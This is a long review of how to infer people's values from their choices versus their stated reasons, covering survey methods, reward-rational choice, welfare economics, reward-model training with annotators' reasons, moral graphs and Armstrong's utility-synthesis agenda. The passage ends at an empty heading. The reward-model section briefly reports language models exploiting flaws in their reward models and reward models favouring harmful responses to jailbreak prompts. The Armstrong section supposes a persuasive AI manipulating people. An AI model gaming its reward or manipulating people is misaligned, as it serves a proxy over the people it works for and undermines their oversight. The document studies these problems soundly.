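Method MC starts from the ranking by choices and corrects it with the motivations. Suppose the participant mentions only leadership in their motivation for policy 3. Cost-effectiveness, cooperation and nature rank above leadership but weren't mentioned, so MC changes their entries for policy 3 to 0. Nature's entry was already 0, but cost-effectiveness and cooperation lose 30 points each, and cooperation falls from second place to fourth.

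Cost-effectiveness and nature now tie at 70. Method TB breaks such a tie by putting nature first if at least one motivation mentions nature and none mentions cost-effectiveness.

Method MO detects conflicts between motivations. Suppose the participant cites leadership to justify policy 1 and self-determination to justify policy 2, although the matrix links both values to both policies. MO removes the links between self-determination and policy 1 and between leadership and policy 2. With the original points, leadership would drop from 60 to 40 and self-determination from 30 to 20, but the ranking would stay the same. Liscio and colleagues also tested a combined method that applies MO, then MC, then TB.

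MC and MO can turn a 1 in the matrix into a 0 but never a 0 into a 1. Someone might give all 100 points to storage and explain that it would get the villages working together. Cooperation starts with no points because the matrix doesn't link it to storage. MC then deletes the three values that the matrix does link to storage, which leaves all five values at zero. Only the tie-breaker puts cooperation first, so the result is sensible but doesn't depend on the points.

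### How far the results support believing the reasons

Two evaluators who knew the survey read participants' points and motivations and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Where the evaluators agreed, the combined method matched them 2.64 times as often as method C did. MC did much better than C, while MO did slightly worse. The points added little, since motivations alone did nearly as well as the combined method.

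The choice of method would matter to the municipality because, averaged over participants, leadership ranked last under method C (though statistically tied with self-determination) and first under method M.

However, the evaluators' judgments are a shaky standard for these results. Both evaluators judged the same 269 pairs of values and agreed on 122 of them, or 45%. This gives a kappa of 0.247, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The figure of 2.64 comes from those 122 pairs alone, which were presumably the easier ones. The evaluators had also read the motivations. If they tended to believe what people wrote, they would agree with any method that takes the motivations at face value, whether or not that is justified. Liscio and colleagues say the best remedy would be to consult the participants themselves.

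Method C was also a weak baseline because of the matrix. Policies 1 and 2 have a 1 in every row, so points given to them raise all five scores equally and can't affect the ranking. These two policies received just over half of the points on average. Somebody who gave all their points to municipal leadership would get the same five-way tie as somebody who gave them all to residents acting for themselves. No split of the points could rank another value above cost-effectiveness, or leadership above cooperation, since cooperation has a 1 wherever leadership does. Yet of the 604 mentions of values in motivations for policy 1, 349 were of leadership and only 35 of self-determination. A matrix that recorded such differences might have made the choices far more informative. The study therefore shows only that motivations outperformed choices when the choices were interpreted with this particular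 matrix.

### Choosing whom to question

When points and motivations conflict, the software may have misread the motivation, in which case the participant can correct it. Or the participant may really be inconsistent, and might want to change the points or add a reason. Liscio and colleagues point out in a separate paper that the list of values may also be missing something the person cares about. They imagine Amber, a participant in an online debate on COVID-19 rules whose inferred values look unusual. Her AI assistant would ask why she upvoted a particular proposal, because people find it easier to express their values in concrete situations.

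Few participants have time for such conversations, so the energy study tested asking first the people whose value ranking based on choices differed most from the one based on their motivations. In a simulation, a language model learned to label the values in motivations. It started with correct labels for 10% of the participants and received labels for 39 more people in each round. Choosing people by the conflict between their rankings didn't clearly beat choosing them at random or choosing the motivations that the model was least sure about.

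The strategy tended to pick people who had written very little. Their rankings by motivation consisted mostly of ties, which put them far from their rankings by choice even when nothing they wrote contradicted those choices. The simulation also only looked up labels that the annotators had already made. Nobody who was really inconsistent was asked to explain, so that part of the idea remains untested.

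### A separate reliability for each source

Under a rule of priority, a stated reason wins however weak it is and however strongly the choices point the other way. Jeon and colleagues offer a more flexible approach, which they call reward-rational choice. It treats every kind of feedback as a noisily rational choice from some set of options. Somebody who switches off a robot has chosen that over letting it carry on, and somebody who gives an instruction has chosen it over other things they could have said. If the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward function $r$, their joint likelihood is

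$$P(c_1, \dots, c_n \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp\big(\beta_i\, r(\psi_i(c_i))\big)}{\sum_{c \in C_i} \exp\big(\beta_i\, r(\psi_i(c))\big)}$$

Here $c_i$ is the option the person chose, $C_i$ is the set they chose from, and the grounding function $\psi_i$ turns an option into behaviour that the reward function can score. For example, it turns "Avoid the rug" into all the routes that avoid the rug. Each kind of feedback has its own $\beta_i$, which sets how much weight that feedback gets.

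Take the household with the coal contract. Suppose coal is worth 1 more than wind to a household that cares about money, and 1 less to one that cares about the climate. Choosing coal then multiplies the odds of the money motive by $e^{\beta_{\text{choice}}}$. Suppose also that saying "emissions matter most" amounts to asking for wind, and that the household could have asked for coal instead. The statement divides the odds by $e^{\beta_{\text{statement}}}$. If the two motives start out equally likely, the odds of money against climate become

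$$e^{\,\beta_{\text{choice}} - \beta_{\text{statement}}}$$

| $\beta$ for the choice | $\beta$ for the statement | Climate motive afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 27% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 88% |

Always believing the stated reason is the extreme case, in which the statement's $\beta$ is far larger than the choice's. With less extreme weights, repeated choices can outweigh a statement, as four independent choices of coal would in the last row. Four annual renewals the household made out of habit would not be independent, so they should count for little more than one choice.

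This framework fits explanations less neatly than instructions because it assumes that people speak to get the behaviour they want. When the household explains its solar panels on a subsidy form, "to save money" and "for the climate" both correspond to buying the panels. The formula would make the two statements equally likely whatever the motive, so the observer would learn nothing from the explanation. The observer could instead treat the explanation as a guide to another decision where the two motives would lead to different choices, such as between coal and wind, or could add a separate model of how truthfully people explain themselves.

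### Calibrating the sources

The weights are accurate only if the estimates of $\beta$ are. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) estimate $\beta$ by asking people to pursue a goal that the observer already knows. An observer could ask the household to pick contracts for an imaginary customer who cares only about price. If the household picks the better contract 88% of the time when that contract is worth 1 more, then $\beta = \ln(0.88/0.12) \approx 2$. The observer would repeat the exercise for each kind of feedback.

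*Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) connects $\beta$ to how much a person loses through mistakes. Of all the patterns of choice with the same average loss, noisy rationality has the highest entropy, so it makes no further assumptions about the person. Each average loss corresponds to exactly one $\beta$. In the example, 12% of the household's choices each lose 1, so its average loss is 0.12.

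Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who gave feedback about routes on small grids. Estimating $\beta$ from 20 pieces of calibration feedback worked about as well as knowing its true value. Setting $\beta$ to 1 for everyone, a common default, did much worse when the simulated people were very noisy. The estimates also helped with some systematic biases, such as short-sightedness, but not with excessive optimism. A correct model of the bias often did much better than a well-chosen $\beta$.

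Overestimating $\beta$ did more damage than underestimating it. If a household makes a mistake that loses it 1 unit of reward, its true reward function has a likelihood of 0.27 at $\beta = 1$ but only 0.007 at $\beta = 5$, so an observer who overestimates the household's reliability would nearly rule out the true reward function after one mistake. If the household never makes mistakes, its true reward function fits its choices at least as well as any other, however low the observer sets $\beta$. An observer who isn't sure how reliable a source is should therefore guess a low $\beta$.

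The value of $\beta$ also affects which question to ask. When people were reliable, the observer learned most from demonstrations, in which people show the whole behaviour they want. It learned more from a choice between two options when people were very noisy, because a well-chosen pair leaves out the options that would reveal little. This might be a reason to ask an unreliable household "money or climate?" instead of "why?", although Ericsson and Simon would warn that such a question can prompt the answer.

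Ghosal and colleagues also tested calibration on seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known goals. Slippery controls made the demonstrations hard. Estimating $\beta$ helped with the demonstrations but made little difference to the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request.

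As Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge, this method requires assigning people a goal. That is a serious limitation for stated reasons, because a household might describe an imaginary customer's priorities perfectly and still be wrong about its own. The exercise tests only how well the household can express a goal, so the resulting $\beta$ would probably be too high, which is the more harmful error. Morris and colleagues' comparison of reported and fitted weights comes closer to what an observer needs, but it uses choices as the standard, so it can't show which source to believe when the two disagree.

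Another option is to trust one signal and use it to interpret the others. Milli did this on Twitter, where likes, clicks and replies are all unreliable signs that a user values a post. The model treats a rarer, more deliberate signal, such as a request not to see a post, as strong evidence of what the user values, and uses it to learn how the other signals relate to value. An electricity supplier could perhaps use cancellations in the same way. This approach still requires a normative assumption about which signal to trust.

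### When both sources seem certain

Multiplying the likelihoods from two sources can go badly wrong if the sources contradict each other and the observer is confident in both. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. Perhaps she only says it to impress her friends, or perhaps she wants to eat healthily and gives in to temptation. In either case, the observer's model of one source is wrong.

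Suppose the observer also considers that Alice might like pasta best, and gives the three foods equal prior probabilities. The likelihoods here are invented.

| Alice likes best | Likelihood of her words | Likelihood of her choices | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 21% |
| Cake | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 | 21% |
| Pasta | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 58% |

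Pasta ranks as the most likely preference, although Alice has neither asked for it nor eaten it. Her requests and her meals each almost rule out the food that the other most supports, which leaves a hypothesis that neither supports.

When a person's choices conflict with their stated reasons, Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend considering a broader range of preferences the person might have. In their example, an assistant has to book Alice a flight and can choose between nine hours for $1, five hours for $2, two hours for $6 and one hour for $9. She has asked for the shortest flight but has usually taken cheap ones. The assistant would do better to consider every trade-off between these two extremes, including those that favour the two-hour flight, and ask Alice before booking. If it averaged the weights on price and time implied by her request and her past choices, it would confidently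 book the five-hour flight.

Their own method simulates behaviour that follows the two conflicting reward functions in varying proportions, then looks for single reward functions that would explain each mixture. They prove that an agent following any of the resulting reward functions will do at least as well, by Alice's true values, as one following the worse of the original two. In a toy kitchen, the ideal agent would make dough, which it needs for both cake and toast, and then wait for more information. The method came closer to this than most of the alternatives, though it sometimes did nothing. This caution is a drawback if Alice is hungry and one of the sources was right.

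Different evidence might settle whether cake is a temptation. Milli analyses a model by Gul and Pesendorfer in which people first choose a menu and later choose from it under temptation. Only the choice between menus can reveal what people wanted beforehand, provided they foresee the temptation. If Alice chooses a café that doesn't serve cake over one that serves both cake and toast, her choice is behavioural evidence that supports what she says.

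Both sources are usually worth keeping even if they conflict. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that if neither of two sources resolves everything the other does, combining them leaves less ambiguity about the reward function than either does alone. The paper adds that most data sources seem to share similar ambiguities within one environment. More coal-or-wind choices under the same tariff may therefore add little, whereas a stated reason could help with a question that those choices leave open. The theorem covers only what a source leaves undecided, so it does not protect against a source that the observer has misread.

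### Which choices count for welfare

Economists who assess policies also must decide what to do when people's choices are inconsistent. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a criterion that never overrules a choice. Roughly, one option is better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Under weak assumptions, this relation has no cycles, so it can be used to compare policies. They also show that no other criterion can distinguish more options without sometimes overruling a choice.

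Suppose the household picks wind when an advertisement lists emissions first and coal when it lists prices first. The criterion then ranks neither above the other. If the household never picks an expensive coal contract when either of these is available, the criterion still ranks both above the expensive one. According to *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, the advantage of this approach is that it avoids unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying objectives. An observer who uses it doesn't have to separate the household's reward function from its planner, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed can't be done from behaviour alone.

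The criterion avoids that problem by offering no help in the cases where an adviser would be most useful. It doesn't rank wind against coal, and it counts any mistake that people make consistently as the better choice. If the household is too impatient and always refuses unsubsidised panels, refusing them counts as better for it, regardless of any regret the household reports.

Random errors are also a problem, because a single exception removes a ranking. A household that picks the better contract 88% of the time has only a 28% chance of picking it ten times in a row. With enough observations of someone who makes random errors, the criterion would rank almost nothing.

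Bernheim and Rangel allow for "principled refinements", and stated reasons might be useful there. If the household says it misread the label on a coal contract, an economist could exclude that choice and apply the criterion to the rest. The reason would then affect which choices count, without itself counting as a preference. Bernheim says in a later paper, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, that he no longer agrees with all his earlier positions. His list of competing approaches includes classifying some choices as mistakes and asking people how happy they are, and he remarks that the field can look like a free-for-all.

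### Noise that looks like a conflict

Some conflicts may not need resolving, because random error can make consistent people look inconsistent. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) study a well-known conflict between choices and valuations. Researchers can ask people to choose between a lottery and a sure payment, or to state the sure payment they would value as much as the lottery. Since the 1970s, experiments have usually found that people seem more cautious when they choose than when they state a value. Some researchers concluded that people have no stable preferences, and others that at least one of the methods is biased.

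Suppose a lottery is worth $16 to somebody who can choose between it and a sure $14. Suppose also that noise has a standard deviation of $4 in their choices and $2 in their valuations. They will choose the sure payment 31% of the time, but will value the lottery at less than $14 only 16% of the time. They look about twice as cautious when choosing, even though their preference is the same in both tasks.

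For one person with stable preferences and symmetric noise, the two percentages need only fall on the same side of 50%. Predictions for a group are even looser because its members differ. Even under the strictest assumptions that O'Donoghue and colleagues make about noise and differences between people, half of all possible pairs of percentages are consistent with stable preferences. They compared these predictions with 323 earlier experiments and 424 newer ones, and found that between 80% and 90% of the results were statistically compatible with stable preferences.

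Noise may not explain all of the conflict. The newer experiments had recorded choices and valuations from the same people, which allowed a more powerful test of whether preferences were stable between the two tasks. When O'Donoghue and colleagues assumed that preferences and noise follow normal distributions, they rejected stability in about 80% of 84 groups of data. The differences had no consistent direction. People were more cautious when choosing in about half of the groups and more cautious when valuing in the rest. The rejections could also mean that the assumption of normal distributions was wrong.

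The same test would be useful for stated reasons. In the energy survey, the rankings by choices and by motivations differed by 8 on average, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 20 (exactly reversed). Each participant split the points and explained the split only once, so nobody can tell how much of that gap was noise. Asking the same people again a few weeks later would show how much their points and reasons vary when their values haven't changed.

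## Annotators' reasons in the training of language models

Developers of language models collect people's choices on a far larger scale than the Dutch energy survey did, but they rarely collect reasons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators usually only mark the better of two responses. Developers assume that the annotators are noisily rational and use their choices to fit a reward model, a neural network that scores responses. They then train the language model to write responses that score well.

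Each comparison adds one bit to the data. If one annotator picks a response because it is accurate and another picks it because it is polite, the reward model gets the same label from both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, but the label does not record these.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) already proposed translating people's comments into training data for reward models, but most of the experiments that measure what reasons add are from 2026.

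### One reward model for many criteria

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's income, their mood, or the criterion they judged by.

In their example, a chatbot advises school students on college applications. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that grant information is worth 10 points to the 20% of users with low incomes and nothing to the rest, while essay tips are worth 1 point to everyone. Grant information is worth more on average (2 points against 1), but 80% of users will choose the tips, so the reward model will score the tips higher.

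Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons like these, however many it has. For example, if grant information were worth only 3 to low-income users, they would make exactly the same choices, but its average value would be 0.6 and the tips should rank higher.

They also prove what the standard method computes instead. It ranks responses by Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. Up to a rescaling, the Borda count of a response $a$ is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other responses:

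$$B(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \text{ beats } b)$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses. The best-fitting scores reproduce each response's overall win rate, so a response that wins more often gets a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often.

The Borda count can disagree with the majority as well as with the average. Suppose annotators compare three answers to a question about solar panels, with 60% judging the answers by what they say about money and 40% by what they say about the climate. One answer is a copy of another with a mistake added.

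| Answer | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payback figures | 5 | 0 | 3.0 | 60% |
| Emissions figures | 1 | 5 | 2.6 | 70% |
| Emissions figures with a mistake | 0 | 4 | 1.6 | 20% |

The payback answer has the highest average value, and a majority prefers it to each of the other two answers. But everyone prefers the correct emissions answer to the flawed copy. This raises the correct emissions answer's win rate, and the reward model scores it about 0.3 higher than the payback answer. If the developers removed the flawed copy, the payback answer would come first. The learned ranking therefore depends partly on which bad answers are in the dataset.

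Hidden context does less harm when it adds the same kind of noise to every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the standard method then usually ranks responses by their average value.

They tested for the problem on a public dataset in which annotators judged half of the response pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They trained reward models on this data, then gave them pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness half preferred the harmful response 3.7% of the time. One trained on both halves did so 25.1% of the time, because the harmful responses were often the more "helpful" ones.

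Their remedy is a reward model that outputs a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that annotators were using different criteria. When they judged each response by the bottom of its range, the best version preferred the harmful response only 13.4% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell by two points. The method can detect that annotators used different criteria without knowing their reasons, but it can't identify those criteria. A written reason such as "I couldn't afford college without this" would have shown the developers what an annotator's criterion was.

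### Rewarding a model for the right reasons

Written reasons are easiest to use with a generative reward model, which writes a critique of both responses before giving a verdict. Developers usually train such a model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when its verdict matches the annotator's and 0 otherwise. Since there are only two possible verdicts, the model can often be right by luck or for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' critiques with human ones. When the model's verdict was right, its critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

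*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns human critiques into a training signal for a reward model. The critiques come from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which expert annotators explain their choices between responses to general, coding, science and multilingual prompts. A language model splits each explanation into separate points and drops the vague ones. The reward model then lists its own reasons, most important first, and gives a verdict. Another language model pairs each human point with at most one of the reward model's reasons.

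In one comparison, a user wanted advertisements of under 100 characters for a game called Tips. The expert made four points, including that response A left out the game's name and went over the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the same response as the expert but matched none of the four points. It praised response B for its emoji and for mentioning the limit in its heading. The larger o3 model matched three of the expert's points.

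The reward for the list is its average precision, which is higher when the matching reasons come early. Suppose the expert made four points and the model's first and third reasons match two of them. The share of reasons so far that match is 1 at the first reason and 2/3 at the third, so the reward is $(1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42$. If the fourth and fifth reasons matched instead, it would be $(1/4 + 2/5)/4 = 0.16$. If the verdict is wrong, the training sets the reward to 0.

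Training on verdicts alone made the model's reasons worse. On average, the model recovered 25% of the experts' points before training and 21% after it, compared with 37% after training with reasons. One-sided praise, in which the model commends one response without comparing it to the other, rose from 18% of reasons to 62% under verdict-only training and nearly disappeared under training with reasons. But the two models matched the annotators' verdicts about equally often during training, so a developer who tracked only the verdicts would have missed the difference.

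Wang, Wang and colleagues give their reward model 1 point for a correct verdict, plus a bonus if the core arguments of its critique sufficiently resemble those of a human critique. Since few datasets contain human critiques, they also train a second model to predict the bonus where they are missing, and keep updating it as the reward model changes. When they gave the bonus only on the data that had human critiques, the result was worse than using no critiques at all.

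In *Text2Grad* (2025), a reward model writes a critique of a response and marks its good and bad phrases, so that training can act on those phrases instead of the whole response.

In *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the language model Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons. It summarised the human reviews in HelpSteer3, and for datasets that recorded only a choice, it composed a reason to fit that choice. The reward model gets a reward of 1 only if its verdict is right and a judge model finds that its critique captures the main argument of the reference reason.

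### Results on held-out judgments

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, used no reference reasons. For each comparison, they sampled eight critiques from two language models. Automatic checks scored whether each critique's claims were supported, whether it covered the important differences, and whether its verdict followed from its reasoning. They trained the reward model to prefer high-scoring critiques, including when all eight reached the right verdict.

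All four studies compared their method with training on choices alone. The table covers the larger model from each study that trained two sizes, the 7-billion-parameter model from Wang, Wang and colleagues, and the Qwen model from Sun and colleagues.

| Study | Source of reasons | Test | Choices only | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Wang and colleagues | Annotators | HelpSteer3 | 71.3% | 73.8% |
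| Lai and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro, partly from human reviews | HelpSteer3 | 75.5% | 76.3% |
| Lai and colleagues | As above | PPE-Preference | 65.7% | 65.7% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Annotators | RM-Bench | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Annotators | JudgeBench | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Sun and colleagues | Automatic checks only | RM-Bench | 73.5% | 76.2% |
| Sun and colleagues | Automatic checks only | JudgeBench | 48.3% | 52.0% |

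The base models and some of the scoring rules differ between rows, so only the last two columns within each row are comparable. HelpSteer3 and PPE-Preference test whether a model can predict people's choices, and the gains there range from 0 to 2.5 points. The HelpSteer3 test set has about 2,000 comparisons, so a gain of 0.8 points could easily be chance. The largest gain is on JudgeBench, a set of hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. On the safety part of RM-Bench, which is probably closer to a question of values, the larger model of Wang, Liu and colleagues scored 93.6% both with and without reasons. On ordinary chat, it scored six points higher with reasons.

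Reasons helped more when developers used the reward model to train another language model. Training with Lai and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter reward model raised the language model's average benchmark score to 61.7, compared with 59.4 when the reward model had learned from choices alone, even though the two reward models predicted human choices almost equally well. Across a handful of reward models, the results of this training correlated at 0.95 with how often the reward model was right for the right reason on HelpSteer3, but only at 0.37 with how often it was right. A language model in training seems to exploit whatever its reward model wrongly rewards, such as bullet points, and ordinary accuracy scores don't reveal this weakness.

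### Reasons that nobody gave

A language model can also explain choices after the fact. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) try to compress a set of choices into a short list of principles, such as "select the more polite output". A language model looks at each pair of responses and proposes principles that would explain the annotator's choice. The algorithm groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group, and tests how often each remaining principle favours the response the annotator picked. It then keeps the principles that best match the annotators' choices. Another language model tests the final list by using it to predict choices that the algorithm hasn't seen.

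Findeis and colleagues reversed all the choices in a standard dataset, so that the worse response counted as the better one. When they asked GPT-4o to pick the best response, it agreed with only 27% of the reversed choices. When they also gave it principles extracted from 65 of these choices, it agreed with 66% of a new set. The principles brought no improvement on the original choices, because the model already shared most people's preferences.

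In other datasets, the algorithm found patterns that annotators might not have recognised. The principle of choosing the response with a numbered list, when it applied, predicted the annotators' choice 73% of the time in one dataset and 72% in another. The annotators may have liked lists, or the responses with lists may have been more thorough. Findeis and colleagues say that they can't validate whether the annotators used any of the principles, and that several sets of principles may explain the same choices equally well.

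An explanation produced in this way is no extra evidence about the person. Write $v$ for the person's values, $c$ for their choices and $m$ for the machine's explanation. The machine sees the choices but not the values, so $P(m \mid c, v) = P(m \mid c)$, and therefore

$$P(v \mid c, m) = P(v \mid c)$$

The household that inferred its motive from its own electricity contract was in the same position. The explanation can still improve predictions, because it draws on the language model's extensive information about what people usually like, which in effect supplies a better prior. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on 1,800 choices between pieces of writing, after removing differences in grammar, factual accuracy and length. Models that wrote out their reasoning predicted 81.8% of the choices, and standard reward models predicted 52.7%. The models generated the reasoning themselves,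 so it can't have added any information about why these particular readers chose as they did.

This suggests that most of the gain in the training experiments comes from more information per label rather than better knowledge of values. The automatic checks of Sun and colleagues improved their reward model on RM-Bench by about as much as human reasons improved the model of Wang, Liu and colleagues. The checks also brought the reward model's critiques closer to what human annotators had written, from a score of 0.22 to 0.26, although the training used no human reasons. Lai and colleagues' method works partly by teaching a small model to judge as Gemini 3 Pro would.

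Many of the annotators' points are also about facts. A comment that an advertisement is too long identifies which of many differences between two responses mattered, and the reward model can learn to count characters from it. But the model's input already included the user's request for fewer than 100 characters, so it learns little about anyone's values from the comment.

Human critiques contain something that the models miss. In a check of 49 examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro told sound critiques from flawed ones 73% of the time on its own and 92% of the time when it compared their main arguments with a human critique. The size of the difference is uncertain with so few examples. The human critiques may have helped because the human noticed an error or cared about something the model overlooked.

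A better test would train one reward model on each annotator's own reasons and another on reasons that a language model wrote for the same choices. If the annotators' reasons contain information about their values, the first model should better predict those annotators' later choices, especially where they disagree with one another. None of the four training studies ran this test, and each fitted a single reward model to all its annotators. Lai and colleagues also had Gemini merge different people's reviews into one coherent reference. The differences between annotators' criteria can therefore remain hidden context even when the data include written reasons.

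### Asking people what they attend to

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) ask people about their values directly. They define a value as a set of criteria that a person attends to when choosing and that matter to them beyond the choice itself. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the second criterion expresses a value.

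Moral graph elicitation begins with a hard question that a user might ask a chatbot. One of the three questions tested came from a Christian girl considering an abortion. GPT-4 interviews each participant about what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If the participant replies with a slogan, GPT-4 asks what good thing it protects, when the participant last lived by it, or what somebody they admire would pay attention to. GPT-4 then writes a "values card" listing what the participant pays attention to, and the participant can edit the card. Two people who both say "honesty" may get different cards, one about doubts over the evidence and the other about whether their words feel true to themselves.

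GPT-4 next writes short stories in which a character moves from one participant's value to another's, and other participants say whether the character became wiser. If a majority agree, the graph gains an arrow between the two values, labelled with a context such as advising someone in distress. PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, then finds the leading values for each context. If people judge value A wiser than B, and value D wiser than A, PageRank also counts the votes for A towards D.

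In a trial with 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and politics, participants took a median of 15 minutes, and the process produced 85 values and 100 arrows. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and a similar share thought the graph was fair even if their own value wasn't ranked wisest. Participants shown a mixture of cards were about as likely to endorse those written for a different question (38.3%) as those written for their own (38.2%), which suggests that the cards aren't tied to a single topic. A value called "Informed Autonomy", from someone who had personally considered an abortion, rose towards the top under PageRank but not in a simple count of votes.

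Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph to later work, so there is no measured gain to compare with those of the reward models. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) still presents the method as part of an emerging line of research. The trial's main results are participants' opinions of the process, which choice-blindness experiments give reason to treat with caution. In those experiments, some people defended choosing a photograph they had in fact rejected, so participants might also approve a well-written card that doesn't quite match their values. Giving some participants a stranger's card would show how often this happens.

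The interview asks about attention, which Ericsson and Simon thought people could report. But they trusted reports most when people gave them during the decision, and the interview asks about imagined advice and remembered occasions. GPT-4 also writes each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. If it could write an equally convincing story in the opposite direction, an arrow would reflect the story more than the values. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model could bias the results. The arrows formed only one small cycle, which is some evidence of consistent judgments, but consistent biases in GPT-4's stories could have produced the same pattern.

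The graph keeps information that a pairwise label loses, since each arrow records the context in which people judged one value wiser. When two values conflicted, Klingefjord and colleagues looked for a third value that both sides considered wiser than their own. In the roughly 4% of cases where they found none, the graph makes no recommendation.

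## Combining many partial preferences into one utility function

The moral graph records which values people judge wiser in a given context, but an AI system acting for one household also has to account for how much of one value the household would give up for another. In 2019, Armstrong published a research agenda for working this out from what goes on in a person's mind. His plan is to gather very many small preferences, many of them vague or contradictory, and combine them into one utility function. He estimated at least a 10% chance that this approach would lead to a safe AI system, and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would be very useful for other methods.

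Armstrong describes synthesising the utility function rather than learning it, because he doesn't think people already have a finished one to discover. The function covers one person at roughly one moment. He wants it to be adequate rather than elegant, since a neater function might leave out things the person cares about.

### Preferences inside mental models

A partial preference is a comparison a person makes, within their mental model, between situations that differ along one dimension, other things equal. Somebody may prefer being rich to being poor, or want to avoid an alley for fear of a mugging. If someone in the solar-panel household pictures next winter's electricity bill and thinks a smaller one would be better, that thought is a partial preference even if nobody says it aloud or acts on it. Each partial preference has a direction, and a weight that measures how strongly the person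 holds it.

Armstrong calls it a normative assumption to treat these thoughts as the person's preferences. Someone else could base the preferences on the person's feelings of pleasure, or on the conclusions they would reach after years of reflection, and no fact about the brain would prove either choice wrong.

The assumption avoids the impossibility result because that result is about behaviour, while mental models are part of the process in the brain that produces behaviour. A household that loves low bills and one that hates them but always chooses against its own preferences could buy the same panels, yet they would think differently when they opened the bill. An observer still has to identify which brain states represent the judgement that something is better, which is a case of symbol grounding. An observer who confused "better" with "worse" would again infer the reversed reward function.

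The thoughts can also be mistaken. One critic imagines an AI system that correctly finds that a person wants lots of cheesecake and fills the world with it, but the person feels no happier. Armstrong allows for this by treating a partial preference as factually wrong when it includes a lasting satisfaction that the person wouldn't feel. This seems right, but it means that the person's later feelings can override their mental model.

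The first version of the definition compared two fixed situations, so it could not express a thought as simple as "the more people smile, the better the world is". *Toy model piece 1* revised it to fix this. *Toy model piece #4* revised it again because "other things equal" doesn't always make sense across very different worlds. A village can hold perhaps thousands of people and a civilisation spread across the stars vastly more, so the population can't vary over its whole range while the kind of world stays the same.

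### Questions that leave the person unchanged

People have only a few preferences in mind at any time. Asking about others can bring them to mind, but it can also create preferences that weren't there before. Armstrong's solution is the one-step hypothetical. *One-step hypothetical preferences* describes this as a short prompt, such as a friend's question, an email or something on television, that makes a person imagine a situation and judge it. The person needn't answer. Each prompt must be the first in some period, such as a week, so that earlier prompts don't influence the reaction.

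The prompts can raise new issues, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights, but they cannot include long arguments, because Armstrong thinks people will endorse almost anything if manipulated enough. He is also wary of conditional preferences such as "if I hear a convincing argument for something, I want to prefer it", which a persuasive AI system could exploit to manipulate people. He accepts a conditional preference only if a short stream of information could meet its condition.

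A short question can set off a long train of thought. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives the example of whether ten firefighters should go into the burning Notre-Dame to save a relic, with a 10% chance that all of them die. Somebody who works out an answer has probably used several mental models, about the relic, the firefighters and the odds. Armstrong wants to separate such composite preferences from the simple ones that make them up.

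In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) imagines asking someone at different times and in different words what they would pay for a small violin. The answers average about 5.5, but they vary with the time of day and with whether the question describes the violin as handmade. One could take the average, or ask whether the morning or the evening self represents the person better. In practice, an AI system could ask only one or two of these questions before the person's attitude to the violin changed, so it would have to estimate the other answers, for instance from how the same person prices other objects in the evening.

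A commenter doubted that the later answers are the tainted ones, arguing that opinions usually improve as people think longer. Using first reactions protects a person against manipulation, but considered answers may be closer to what the person would endorse. Armstrong leaves this reflection to a later stage, when meta-preferences are applied.

Another reader worried that somebody might answer the question about Neanderthals at random, then stick to that answer to stay consistent. This matters less for hypotheticals, because each one starts from a person who hasn't yet answered the others. The answers will still contradict one another, but *One-step hypothetical preferences* treats the contradictions as information too, because their pattern shows which wordings lead to which judgments.

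### Weights and generalisation

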